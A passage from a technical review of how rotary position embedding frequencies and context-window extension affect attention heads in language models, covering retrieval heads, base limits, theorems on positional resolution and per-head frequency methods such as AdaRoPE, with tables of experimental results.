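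Nearly all the retrieval heads kept their role after training on longer text. In models with 128-dimensional heads, the average number of retrieval heads over three runs rose from 4 to 7, and all the original ones remained. With 256 dimensions, the average was 8.33 both before and after, and 8 of these were the same heads. With 512 dimensions, the average rose from 5 to 6.33, again with none lost. Training on longer text therefore preserves retrieval heads and can add new ones even when the rotations stay the same. The increase in Hunyuan-A13B may also come more from the training than from the new base, although its architecture is very different from that of these models.

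### The same heads can work better or worse

A head can remain a retrieval head while its usefulness changes. In Hunyuan-A13B, needle accuracy reached 100 per cent by 50 billion tokens, but the perplexity of the answers kept falling until about 150 billion. The average retrieval score of the original heads had a mean correlation of 0.79 with performance on three long-text benchmarks. The correlation is based on only six checkpoints, and most abilities improve during training, so it doesn't show that stronger retrieval heads caused the gains.

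Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, intervened on the heads directly. They extended Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by raising its RoPE base to about 6.3 million, then fine-tuned the attention layers of separate copies on different data, real or synthetic. All the copies had the same RoPE frequencies, so any differences between them came from the data.

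On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the copy of the model trained on real data had 129 heads with a retrieval score above zero. Copies trained on artificial data had between 67 and 112, and 76 to 87 per cent of those were among the 129. Even so, the copies trained on artificial data answered real questions worse.

To test whether the shared heads were part of the problem, Zhao and colleagues ran the same text through two copies of the model, one trained on symbolic look-up tables and one on real data. They then replaced the outputs of selected heads in the symbolic copy with those from the real-data copy. On single-step questions, the symbolic copy originally had an F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, of 0.48. Replacing the outputs of 71 shared heads raised it to 0.73. Replacing those of 71 random heads gave 0.50, and replacing those of 71 heads that only the real-data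 copy used for retrieval gave 0.43.

The shared heads were evidently still the right ones for retrieval, but they worked less well after training on artificial data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that changes in lower layers altered the vectors these heads received. Replacing the shared heads was a less reliable repair on MuSiQue, where it improved two of six copies and made three worse. The study did not compare its models with the original Llama-3, so it shows how training data affects retrieval heads after the RoPE base is changed, but not how many heads kept their roles through that change.

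The task used to detect retrieval heads also affects which heads are identified. In the copies trained on real data, the heads' scores on the two question-answering tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same pattern across heads. The similarity was only 0.44 between single-step questions and a task of citing the right document. A head that keeps its role in a needle test may therefore change it in another task.

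Tokui and colleagues tested how much of the adaptation takes place inside the attention heads. They repeated the long training with every query, key, value and output matrix frozen, while the embeddings, feed-forward layers and normalisation gains stayed trainable. The table shows average RULER gains across texts of 4,096 to 262,144 tokens. The baseline is the model before long training, with its attention scores scaled for long texts.

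| Head dimensions | Gain with frozen matrices | Further gain from training them |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | −0.01 | 2.19 |
| 256 | 3.97 | 1.85 |
| 512 | 7.35 | 2.32 |

In the wider heads, most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere in the model. These heads can keep the same weights and still retrieve better because they receive different inputs. At 128 dimensions, the usual size in Llama models, the whole gain over the scaled baseline required training the attention matrices. Scores varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.75 points for the fully trained 128-dimensional models, so these gains are rough estimates.

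### Attention becomes sharper with longer training texts

To study what goes wrong when extended models fail to retrieve a needle, Zhong and colleagues measured attention entropy, which is zero if one token gets all the attention and ln n if n tokens share it equally. In Llama-2-7B, retrieval failures often occurred at the lengths and needle positions with the highest mean entropy. Entropy also rose with text length, as expected when attention is spread over more tokens.

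Zhong and colleagues then used the raised-base method to train two models on the same total number of tokens, one in texts of 4,096 tokens and the other in texts of 32,000. The model trained on short texts had nearly the same attention entropy as before. The one trained on long texts had much lower entropy and found many more needles. At a test length of about 64,000 tokens, its entropy was generally below 5. If they used natural logarithms, an entropy of 5 is equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 150 tokens.

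This is good evidence that longer training texts sharpen attention, because the frequencies and the amount of training were the same. It is weaker evidence that spread-out attention causes retrieval errors, since a head may spread its attention because it found no match. Tokui and colleagues also found that sharper attention did not fully explain why their wider heads gained more from long training.

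Retrieval heads can also fail by attending mainly to the first token, as Wu and colleagues found in hallucinated answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Attention concentrated on one token has low entropy. The two findings are compatible, because retrieval heads are only about 5 per cent of all heads and have little effect on a model-wide mean. This also matches the failure suggested earlier for YaRN without retraining, in which heads still attend to the first token by default but no longer detect a distant match.

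### Position heads and induction heads

Retrieval scores also provide indirect evidence about other heads. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* describes a method, RazorAttention, that divides retrieval heads into echo heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, and induction heads, which attend to the token that followed such a copy.

The retrieval score mainly detects induction heads. Suppose a model is copying "eat a sandwich" from a text and has just written "a". An induction head attends to "sandwich" in the text, and this raises its score because the model writes that token next. An echo head attends to the earlier "a", which doesn't raise its score. Stable retrieval scores therefore suggest that induction heads also keep their role after context extension.

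Induction heads are usually thought to depend on a previous-token head in a lower layer, which adds information about the preceding token to each position. If extension permanently displaced these previous-token heads, word-for-word copying should fail. Successful copying after training suggests that the model still has working previous-token heads, though they may not be the original ones. None of these studies tracked previous-token heads, circuits of several heads, or learned features from before extension to after it.

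Zhong and colleagues measured average attention patterns, which provide a more direct but less specific comparison. Even after fine-tuning at the original length, models extended with position interpolation had an average pattern far from the original. Fine-tuning could still have taught the heads to use new patterns.

Zhong and colleagues also compared the models with Llama-3 on texts of 8,192 tokens. The model with the raised base had average attention most similar to Llama-3's, followed by the models with YaRN, position interpolation and the original frequencies. This ranking is weak evidence about the roles of heads, because Llama-3 was trained separately and its individual heads do not correspond to Llama-2's.

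Oka and colleagues studied position heads in small models trained from scratch on 512-token texts. The heads were present with a base of 10,000 and with a base of 512. They changed little when the base was raised from 512 to 1,024 after training, with no further training on longer texts. This small change agrees with the earlier calculation for NTK-aware scaling, since doubling the base slows the fastest pairs by only a few per cent.

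### Which pairs contribute before and after

In *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measured how much each rotary pair adds to the attention scores in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and versions of both extended to 64,000 tokens with YaRN. In each head, they sampled queries and keys from 17 texts and recorded the five rotary pairs that added most to each score. Slow pairs dominated in most heads, and the distribution looked much the same before and after extension.

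The similarity suggests that training did not change which pairs contribute most to the heads' attention scores. However, the published averages could hide changes in individual heads that cancel out. A pair can also have a large norm or make a large contribution without affecting the attention weights.

Hong and colleagues then asked whether heads use slower pairs for more distant tokens. For each query, they took the 100 keys with the highest scores and calculated a "dominant dimension", an average of the pair numbers weighted heavily toward the pairs with the largest contributions. In some heads, this number changed steadily with distance. The trend stopped abruptly at about 4,096 tokens in the original Llama-2-7B but continued over the longer window in extended versions.

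They call heads with a strong trend "Positional Heads". These are not position heads in the sense used here, because a head can show the trend while attending to many distances and may select tokens by their content.

Part of the continued trend comes from the scaling itself, which slows the slow pairs further and stretches the old trend over the new window even if the head learns nothing. The rotation may not create the trend either. When Hong and colleagues removed the rotation matrix, the abrupt change past 4,096 tokens disappeared but the plot within that length hardly changed, so the trend at short distances must come largely from the content of the queries and keys.

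To test whether these heads matter, Hong and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the 5 or 10 per cent of heads with the strongest trend, then did the same to an equal number of random heads. In the YaRN version of Llama-2-7B, disabling the selected heads reduced passkey accuracy at all lengths, while disabling random heads did not have this effect. Perplexity rose, but not as sharply as it does in the original model on long texts.

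The results on question answering were mixed. The tests used two other extension methods: SelfExtend, which merges distant positions into groups and needs no training, and CLEX, which learns how to scale the frequencies. The table gives LongBench scores on texts longer than 8,000 tokens.

| Method and task | No heads disabled | Random 10% disabled | Selected 10% disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfExtend, HotpotQA | 40.21 | 31.71 | 5.54 |
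| SelfExtend, 2WikiMQA | 28.07 | 20.45 | 5.15 |
| SelfExtend, MultiFieldQA | 27.25 | 18.97 | 14.28 |
| SelfExtend, Qasper | 21.39 | 3.95 | 3.75 |
| CLEX, HotpotQA | 28.00 | 29.59 | 24.26 |
| CLEX, 2WikiMQA | 9.01 | 14.29 | 12.83 |
| CLEX, MultiFieldQA | 24.75 | 19.75 | 22.63 |
| CLEX, Qasper | 19.94 | 19.70 | 8.66 |

With SelfExtend, disabling the selected heads lowered scores far more than disabling random ones on HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA, which require information from several passages. On Qasper, disabling random heads lowered the score almost as much. With CLEX, the selected heads clearly mattered only on Qasper, and disabling either set of heads raised the score on 2WikiMQA.

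The tests show that some of these heads are important in extended models, but not that they were equally important before extension, because there is no matching test of the original model within its trained length. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse how fine-tuning affects the heads. Their comparison of original and YaRN models does not separate the effects of the new frequencies from those of further training.

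### The high-norm band

Oka and colleagues studied the band of slow pairs with unusually large queries and keys that Barbero and colleagues had found in Gemma 7B. For each head, they found the pair that most often had the largest key norm at a token, then averaged that pair's number over all heads and layers. In a small model trained from scratch, the band was absent after the first pass through the data, clearly visible after the sixth, and stayed in place until training ended after 205 passes.

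They propose that training favours the pair whose cosine varies most over the trained length. If a pair turns through x = ω_i L radians over that length, the variance of its cosine is

V(x) = 1/2 + sin(2x)/(4x) − (sin x / x)².

A pair that hardly turns has almost no variance, and one that makes many turns has a variance close to 1/2. The maximum, about 0.54, is at x = 3.657, or 0.58 of a turn. Solving for the pair number gives

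predicted pair = (d/2) log_b(L/3.657).

For Llama-2-7B this is pair 49. The result is close to the half turn in Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie's theorem and to the dominant pair's 0.45 of a turn in *LeRoPE*.

The formula works well for the large models, with measured averages between 1 and 10 pairs slower than predicted. It also works for the small models Oka and colleagues use to check it, whose base equals their trained length. It does much worse for some of their other small models. With a base of 500,000 and texts of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives pair 31, but the measured average was 16.6. The variance argument therefore cannot fully explain where the band forms.

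Oka and colleagues found that the band stayed in roughly the same place after extension. The table adds the formula's prediction for each extended model, calculated from that model's new frequencies and window. The prediction for LongRoPE assumes that the method divided the predicted pair's frequency by exactly the extension factor.

| Original model and extension | Predicted before | Predicted after | Measured before | Measured after |
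|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, YaRN | 49 | 49 | 53.5 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, Llama 3.1's rule | 38 | 41 | 43.4 | 40.5 |
| Phi-3-small, LongRoPE | 36 | 36 | 36.7 | 39.3 |

They conclude that extended models inherit the band from the original training. But the formula depends only on the total angle that a pair turns through over the window, and full interpolation keeps that angle the same. The predicted pair would therefore stay the same even if the model relearned its band from scratch. YaRN fully interpolates all slow pairs, including pair 49, so a stable band in the YaRN model is consistent with either inheritance or relearning.

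Llama 3.1 is a better test, because it slows the slow pairs by a factor of 8 while its window grows by a factor of 16. The formula's best pair moves from 38 to 41, but the measured band moved about three places in the opposite direction. This is weak evidence against relearning, because the shift is smaller than some of the formula's errors and Llama 3.1 may differ from Llama 3 in more than its context length.

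A large increase in the base would make the two explanations easier to tell apart. For Code Llama, with a base of 1 million and training texts of 16,384 tokens, the formula gives pair 39. If the model inherited its band from Llama 2, the band should still be near pair 50. Oka and colleagues did not measure Code Llama or any other model whose base had changed this much after the original training.

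They did test whether the band's original position affects later extension. Setting the base equal to the trained length puts the band among the slowest pairs. In small models trained on 512-token texts, this raised perplexity slightly at the trained length (19.58, against 19.39 with a base of 10,000) but roughly halved it at 1,512 tokens (21.19 against 43.63).

The contrast between the two models remained after Oka and colleagues used YaRN to train both on texts of 1,512 tokens, raising the smaller base to 1,512. At 15,512 tokens, the model with the smaller base had a perplexity of 20.51, while the other had 52.59. They attribute this gap to the preserved band. But the two models also had different frequencies throughout, so the gap could have arisen without any inheritance from earlier training.

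### Un-rotating slow pairs after extension

The un-rotating experiment described earlier tests more directly whether heads use the rotation of their slow pairs, and Oka and colleagues also ran it on extended models. The next table compares the perplexity of the Llama models before and after extension, again on texts of 4,096 tokens, with the largest angle removed in brackets.

| Model | All pairs rotating | Slowest 10% un-rotated | Slowest 25% un-rotated | Slowest 50% un-rotated |
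|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.54 | 2.58 (56°) | above 100 (235°) | above 100 (6.5 turns) |
| Llama-2-7B with YaRN | 2.81 | 5.08 (3.5°) | above 100 (15°) | above 100 (1.5 turns) |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.29 | 2.29 (1.6°) | 2.29 (12°) | 84.50 (332°) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.29 | 2.29 (0.2°) | 2.29 (1.6°) | 5.53 (123°) |

In the Llama 3 models, removing the rotation from the slowest half of the pairs does much less harm after extension. This is expected from the angles, since those pairs then turn less over the same text.

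The YaRN model does the opposite. Its slowest tenth of pairs turns by at most 3.5 degrees, a sixteenth of the original angle, but un-rotating them nearly doubles perplexity. Removing 3.5 degrees changes a pair's contribution by at most 6 per cent of its amplitude, yet it does more harm than removing 56 degrees did before. If this is because the heads came to depend more on these pairs during the long training, the amplitudes would have to be many times larger, but Oka and colleagues saw no such change in the band.

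The temperature is a more likely cause. Implementations of YaRN usually apply it by multiplying the rotation's cosines and sines by √(1/t). If Oka and colleagues un-rotated a pair by setting its cosine to 1 and its sine to 0, they would also have removed this factor. At s = 16, this would reduce the pair's contribution to 61 per cent of its intended size, a much greater change than losing a few degrees of rotation. They do not state whether they kept the temperature for the un-rotated pairs.

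This would also explain the result for the slowest quarter of pairs. Un-rotating them removes at most 15 degrees of rotation in the YaRN model and breaks it, while removing 12 degrees in Llama-3-8B does no harm. The quarter includes the high-norm band, where a 39 per cent cut would be especially damaging. Un-rotating the slowest quarter had no effect in Llama 3.1, whose rule has no temperature. Repeating the YaRN test with the temperature kept on every pair would show whether the heads depend on such small rotations.

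## Which tasks gain or lose from rescaling, and can any choice of frequencies avoid the loss?

Slowing the rotations helps with tasks whose relevant distances grow with the text, but harms tasks that depend on fixed offsets between nearby tokens. A single rotary pair cannot avoid this trade-off, because slowing it to cover a longer text also makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart. Several theorems extend the trade-off to whole attention scores, and some derive a limit on context length from it. But these limits apply to one head, or to one comparison within a head, and a model can use some heads to cover long texts and others to tell neighbouring positions apart.

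### Range and resolution

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie analyse position interpolation with the contrast measure from their frequency-matching theorem, 1 − cos(ω_i r). A pair's field, π/ω_i, is half its wavelength. Its resolution length, arccos(1 − τ)/ω_i, is the shortest distance at which the contrast reaches a chosen threshold τ. Position interpolation divides the frequency by s, which multiplies both lengths by s. In Llama-2-7B, pair 20 has a field of 56 tokens and, for τ = 1, a resolution length of 28 tokens. At s = 8 these become 447 and 224 tokens.

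The effect of rescaling on a task depends on how the task's relevant distances change as the text grows. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie call a task self-similar if every relevant distance r becomes sr in a text s times as long. Interpolation, which divides each frequency ω_i by s, loses nothing on such a task. Since (ω_i/s)(sr) = ω_i r, each pair gives the same average contrast as before. Dividing the best frequency for the short text by s gives the best one for the long text. If the relevant distances stay the same, a slowed pair that covers them gives less contrast at each distance.

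They demonstrated both cases with one small network. Each training sequence had eight items, each followed by its label, and then a query. The correct answer was always the fifth item's label, which is just past the middle of the sequence and seven tokens before the query. The network could therefore succeed by attending either to the middle or to a fixed offset from the query.

Tests on sequences of 16 items show which of the two strategies the network learned. With unchanged frequencies, it attended to the same offset as before, so it had learned the fixed offset. With interpolation at s = 2, its attention moved towards the middle. Interpolation therefore helps if the longer task requires the middle item and hurts if it requires the item at the old offset. Even when interpolation helps, it is slightly inexact, because it stretches an offset of 7 to 14, while the new middle label is 15 tokens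 back.

### Arithmetic and ordinary text

Arithmetic is a more realistic task with fixed offsets. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie tested Llama-2-7B, without further training, on long sequences of random problems with one- to five-digit numbers. Longer sequences contain more problems, but the digits within each problem stay the same distance apart. The table gives perplexity by position in the sequence.

| Version | Tokens 0–2,047 | 2,048–4,095 | 4,096–8,191 | 8,192–16,383 |
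|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frequencies | 2.09 | 2.05 | above 100 | above 100 |
| Interpolation, s = 2 | 5.26 | 4.70 | 4.39 | – |
| Interpolation, s = 4 | 18.37 | 16.54 | 15.80 | 15.38 |

The interpolated models do much worse than the original even over the first 2,048 tokens, which the original handles without difficulty. The harm there comes from coarser resolution rather than text length. At s = 4, perplexity on the answer tokens is about 16, worse than the 10 that guessing uniformly among the ten digits would give. Beyond 4,096 tokens, interpolation still improves perplexity greatly, but few of the answers are correct.

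Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie contrast these results with Chen and colleagues' perplexities on books, which stay close to 7 after interpolation. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the tasks because Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their models. Without fine-tuning, interpolation at s = 4 multiplied perplexity by 2.2 on books in the first Llama 7B and by about 7.5 on arithmetic in Llama-2-7B. Perplexity still rises more on arithmetic, as the theory predicts, but it also rises on ordinary text.

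A test of whether language is self-similar measured the mutual information between tokens at different distances, which is how much knowing one token reduces uncertainty about the other. The test used tokenizers with different vocabulary sizes to imitate a change of scale, since a larger vocabulary packs more text into each token and so shortens every distance counted in tokens. The curves of mutual information against distance kept a similar shape across tokenizers, falling quickly at first but staying above zero over long ranges.

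This evidence is indirect, because changing the tokenizer does not make a text longer. A longer book adds distant dependencies without stretching the local ones, since the previous word is still one word away. Because language mixes short and long dependencies, YaRN should suit it better than uniform interpolation. The arithmetic test covers only interpolation, so it doesn't show how much of the loss YaRN would avoid.

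LongRoPE2 and dynamic scaling keep the original frequencies for short texts, but this does not help with a local task inside a long text, such as an addition problem at position 10,000.

### How high must the base be?

Men and colleagues ask at what distance a head can still prefer a similar token to a random one. They assume that the coordinates of a query are independent and all have the same variance σ². A similar key equals the query plus noise with a mean of zero, while a random key is independent of the query. Before the division by √d, the similar key's expected lead at distance Δ is

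2σ² Σ cos(ω_i Δ).

This sum also describes how the score fades for queries and keys whose coordinates are all 1. Men and colleagues search numerically for the smallest base that keeps the sum at or above zero at every distance up to the context length. The table compares their results with the base that, according to Liu and colleagues' formula, keeps Llama-2-7B's slow pairs within their trained range.

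| Context length (tokens) | Base that keeps slow pairs in range | Men and colleagues' minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10,000 | 27,000 |
| 8,000 | 27,000 | 84,000 |
| 32,000 | 192,000 | 640,000 |
| 64,000 | 515,000 | 2.1 million |
| 128,000 | 1.4 million | 7.8 million |
| 512,000 | 9.9 million | 64 million |
| 1 million | 26 million | 510 million |

The gap between the columns may explain why developers choose bases above the minimum derived from the phase argument. In the Llama-3 extensions described earlier, the better bases were 8 million at 64,000 tokens and 128 to 256 million at 512,000, all above this minimum.

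Men and colleagues tested the predicted minimum base by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 32,000-token texts with various bases. Perplexity hardly differed across bases, but accuracy on a retrieval test with many similar lines dropped sharply when the base was below the predicted minimum. A base of 200,000, just enough to keep the slow pairs in range, gave the best perplexity but very low retrieval accuracy.

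The limit also appeared when Men and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch with a base of 100, on a trillion tokens in texts of 4,096 tokens. The model could retrieve information only from roughly the last 500 tokens. Fine-tuning it on 32,000-token texts with a base of 10,000 lengthened this range, though it stayed far below 32,000 tokens, and a base of 1 million lengthened it further.

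Another experiment compared two rules that both avoid unseen phases. The first used a base of 5 million throughout. The second divided the frequencies of pairs 44 to 63 by 8 and gave the faster pairs a base of about 206,000. After training on 32,000-token texts, accuracy at 30,000 tokens was 27 per cent with the first rule and zero with the second. Avoiding unseen phases was therefore not enough for retrieval here. The cosine sum was never negative with the first rule but was negative at 2,554 distances with the second. This may not explain the gap in accuracy, because the rules also differ in other ways.

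The minimum is too strict as an absolute limit, though. Llama-2-7B's base of 10,000 is below the minimum for the length it was trained on, and by this standard the model should handle fewer than 2,000 tokens. The condition fails if the sum is negative at even one distance. At 4,096 tokens, the smooth part of Llama-2-7B's sum is only about 2 out of a possible 64, while the fast pairs typically add or subtract about 5. So the sum is negative at many distances that the model handles well.

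YaRN fails the condition in the same way. Its slow pairs in Llama-2-7B add only about 1.4 to the sum at the end of the new window, too little to make it positive. Yet Peng and colleagues' YaRN model retrieved almost every passkey at 131,072 tokens. A negative sum evidently doesn't prevent simple retrieval, though it may matter more when many lines resemble the target.

One reason is that the calculation assumes every pair's coordinates have the same variance. Men and colleagues first derive a more general sum, which weights each cosine by the variance of its pair's coordinates. A head can work beyond the calculated length if its content varies mainly in the slowest pairs, but may fall short of it if it relies on faster pairs. They also point out that stacked layers can pass information over longer distances than one layer can reach.

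They leave open whether the base also has an upper limit. Liu (2026), in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, derives several lower limits, and an upper limit from numerical precision. If the base is too high for the precision of the computer's arithmetic, the slowest rotations become too small to register from one token to the next.

### Telling positions and tokens apart

*RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) argues that no base can solve the problem at every context length. It proves that as the context grows, RoPE attention no longer reliably favours nearer positions over much more distant ones, and a key that scores higher than another at one position may score lower at a different position. The probability of each failure approaches one half.

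The one half follows from the score formula. The difference between two keys' scores for the same query is a sum of cosines with RoPE's frequencies. Once every pair of dimensions has rotated many times, the phases at a randomly chosen distance are close to random, so the difference is positive about as often as it is negative. Raising the base slows the rotation, which keeps the order of two tokens' scores stable over longer distances but makes positions harder to distinguish. Du and colleagues prove that no base can preserve both abilities as the context grows.

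The theorem depends only on the length of the context, not its content, so it is general but doesn't closely describe any particular head. One half is the limit as the context grows, and a model may never get close to it. In a 128-dimensional head with a base of 500,000, the slowest pair completes its first turn only after about 2.6 million tokens.

Wu, Du and Peng point to another restriction on the limit of one half. Arguments of this kind rely on approximating the sum of fast rotations with a normal distribution, which has no maximum. With a fixed number of pairs, the sum can never exceed its total amplitude, so a longer context alone cannot make the approximation exact. Wu, Du and Peng therefore state the limit only under an added condition about the shape of the distribution.

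Their own analysis allows any amplitudes, including the very unequal ones in trained heads, and works with windows of finite length. It defines two kinds of failure:

- Semantic reversal occurs when a query prefers one key to another at distance 0, but the preference flips when both keys move to some other distance. Its probability is the share of distances in the window at which this happens.
- Positional insensitivity occurs when moving a key by one token changes the score by less than a chosen fraction ζ of U, where U is √(Σ A_i²), the overall size of the amplitudes.

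Both depend on the fast share r, which is the same square root taken over only the fast pairs, divided by U. A pair counts as fast if it turns often enough over the window for its contribution to average out. Wu, Du and Peng prove that the fast part of the score then has a mean close to zero and a variance close to half its squared amplitude.

Reversal depends strongly on r. Suppose that a single slow pair holds the rest of the amplitude and stays aligned, and that the fast part is roughly normally distributed. The preference then reverses at about 0.7 per cent of distances when r is 0.5, 14 per cent when r is 0.8, and 32 per cent when r is 0.95.

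Low values of r are safer for content but worse for position. In a window of M tokens, a pair too slow to count as fast turns by less than a fixed angle divided by M at each step, so its effect on neighbouring positions shrinks as M grows. Keeping a one-token response of ζ therefore requires

r ≥ (ζ − c/M)/R,

where c and R are constants set by the frequencies and the required precision. This lower limit on r rises with M, and with it the minimum probability of reversal.

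For a fixed query and a fixed pair of keys, the theorem gives a maximum length M_max. In windows longer than M_max, either the preference between the keys reverses at more than a chosen share of distances, or no one-token shift anywhere in the window changes the score comparison by ζ. The theorem holds in windows where the normal approximation has a known maximum error, and only if the chosen share lies within a certain range. It does not guarantee that windows shorter than M_max avoid both problems.

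The theorem also requires the difference between two keys' scores to be stable across the window and to change noticeably from one token to the next. This is demanding because a content head needs only the stability and a position head needs only the change.

### A diagnosis of 49 task settings

Wu, Du and Peng built a diagnostic tool, RoPE Profiler, based on the two kinds of failure. It stores queries and keys while a model runs an ordinary benchmark, then recalculates their scores at other distances without running the model again. From these scores it measures, on average, how stable the preferences between keys are and how much the scores respond to a one-token shift.

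They applied the tool to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 settings drawn from nine benchmark sources. They ranked the settings on each measure and used the gap between the two ranks to estimate which failure was the greater risk. Reasoning tasks tended towards semantic reversal, and retrieval tasks with several keys tended towards positional insensitivity. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.658. The main exceptions were three tasks that involve finding the element next to a target. These were the top three settings for reversal in Qwen but ranked between 34th and 38th in Llama.

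Because these ranks are relative, the higher-ranked half of the settings counts as more prone to reversal even if every task in the set suffers mainly from insensitivity. The ranking therefore shows how tasks differ, but does not show that either failure causes the models' wrong answers.

Wu, Du and Peng then changed the fast pairs in selected heads, without training. They weakened the fast pairs or froze their rotation in the half of the settings more prone to reversal, and strengthened the fast pairs in the other half. Accuracy rose in 63 per cent of the settings on Qwen3-8B, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 65 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by up to 25 points.

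These figures only weakly support the theory. Each is the best result from several intervention strengths, chosen and scored on the same examples, and Wu, Du and Peng describe the search as exploratory. Picking the best of several attempts produces gains by chance. If three useless changes were each equally likely to score above or below the original model, independently of one another, the best of them would beat it in seven out of eight settings on average. Gains in about two thirds of the settings are unimpressive compared with that rate, although real attempts are not independent and can also tie.

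The largest gains may still be real, but they show at most that some models do better on some tasks with different amplitudes, and the theory predicts more than that. A proper test would choose the strength of the change on one set of examples and measure accuracy on another. It would also try the opposite change on each task, because the diagnosis is useful only if the recommended direction works better than the opposite one.

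### Separate frequencies for each head

If tasks and heads need different frequencies, using one rule for the whole model restricts it unnecessarily. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets each head learn its own frequency for every pair of dimensions, except that query heads that share keys also share one learned set of frequencies. Every head also learns how much to sharpen its attention as the text gets longer.

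They motivate sharpening each head separately by measuring how many tokens a head effectively attends to, calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squared attention weights. In Llama-3-8B, one head in the first layer spreads its attention over a few hundred tokens, and this number grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. A head in layer 29 attends to only one or two tokens at any length. A single temperature like YaRN's cannot suit both kinds of head, because a retrieval head has to stay concentrated as more tokens compete for its attention, whereas a head that summarises the text has to spread out.

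Wang and colleagues extended Llama-3-8B's context window from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens in two ways. In the first, they froze the model's weights and trained only the frequencies and scaling factors on 100 books, starting from YaRN's values. In the second, they continued with 600 million tokens of training, using LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights. The table gives average accuracy on seven short tasks and RULER scores at four lengths.

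| Llama-3-8B version | Short tasks | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.79 | 82.37 | – | – | – |
| YaRN, no training | 62.53 | 75.76 | 71.10 | 66.84 | 12.80 |
| AdaRoPE, frozen weights | 63.05 | 82.07 | 77.86 | 70.55 | 51.87 |
| YaRN, then LoRA | 63.99 | 83.34 | 80.23 | 73.84 | 61.60 |
| AdaRoPE, then LoRA and AdaRoPE together | 63.55 | 84.03 | 82.91 | 76.03 | 69.09 |

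With frozen weights, AdaRoPE almost restored the original score at 8,000 tokens and kept the model working at 64,000, where YaRN nearly failed. But AdaRoPE had learned from 100 long texts, which YaRN did not use. After LoRA training, the gap between the two methods at 64,000 tokens shrank from 39 points to 7.5, so the heads can adapt to much of the error caused by a shared rule. All the extended versions were still slightly worse than the original on short tasks.

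Partial versions of the method, tested on the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B, separate the effect of using different frequencies for each head from the effect of learning the frequencies at all. The next table gives RULER scores averaged over the four lengths.

| SmolLM2-1.7B version | Frozen weights | After LoRA training |
|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 17.3 | 29.3 |
| Learned frequencies shared by all heads, separate scaling | 17.5 | 33.0 |
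| YaRN's frequencies, separate scaling | 19.2 | 31.6 |
| Separate frequencies, YaRN's scaling | 15.7 | 33.3 |
| Full AdaRoPE | 22.6 | 37.6 |

Sharing the learned frequencies across heads lowered scores by about 5 points in both settings, which is the most direct evidence here that heads do better with different frequencies. With frozen weights, separate frequencies helped only when each head also had its own scaling. AdaRoPE with frozen weights did not prevent a loss at 8,000 tokens, where this model scored 48.50 before extension and 30.07 after.

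Most of AdaRoPE's learned adjustments to YaRN were in the slow pairs. Early layers moved to lower frequencies and deeper layers to higher ones. These changes also differ from one of the paper's motivating examples, in which Wang and colleagues argue that uniform scaling displaces heads that attend to the previous token. YaRN already leaves the fast pairs in those heads alone, so AdaRoPE's gain over YaRN probably comes from using the slow pairs differently in different heads.

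Separate frequencies help less when a model is trained with them from the start. Across four such models with 430 million to 2.7 billion parameters, average accuracy on the short tasks was 0.91 points higher than with standard RoPE.

### Why a limit on one head need not limit the model

Some tasks seem to need both stable content and exact position, such as finding the word that follows a particular name 50,000 tokens back. To solve this in one step, a single head would have to recognise the name at any distance and also distinguish its position from the next one. The theorem on score comparisons restricts this kind of combination.

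An induction head and the previous-token head below it can do this together without either having to meet that requirement. The previous-token head attends one token back, however long the text is. The induction head can use slow pairs to match the name, because the previous-token head has already recorded which word came before each position.

For both heads to work after rescaling, the lower head's fast pairs must keep their original speed, and the higher head's slow pairs must barely rotate over the new window. One set of frequencies can meet both requirements because the fastest and slowest pairs are separate coordinates.

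The limits weaken further if some pairs don't rotate at all, as in p-RoPE. Those pairs add a constant to the difference between two keys' scores. If the constant is larger than the combined amplitudes of the rotating pairs, the same key scores higher at every length. Removing RoPE after training leaves no rotating pairs, but the heads that used the rotations then have to be retrained.

Du and colleagues dispute that several heads and layers are enough, as their experiments indicate that such architectures do not overcome the limitations they prove for attention scores. This is evidence about what models achieve in practice, but it does not rule out a better arrangement of heads. Training may fail to find such an arrangement, and a model that had one at its original length may lose it when the frequencies change.

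Some tasks are also hard to divide between heads. If a question asks for the number at position 31,000 in a long list of unlabelled numbers, no neighbouring word identifies the answer, so a head in a lower layer has nothing useful to record. The model then has to find the answer by position alone, over a long distance. Urrutia and colleagues' index task is a small version of this problem, and in it the correct position's lead over the others shrinks as the list grows.
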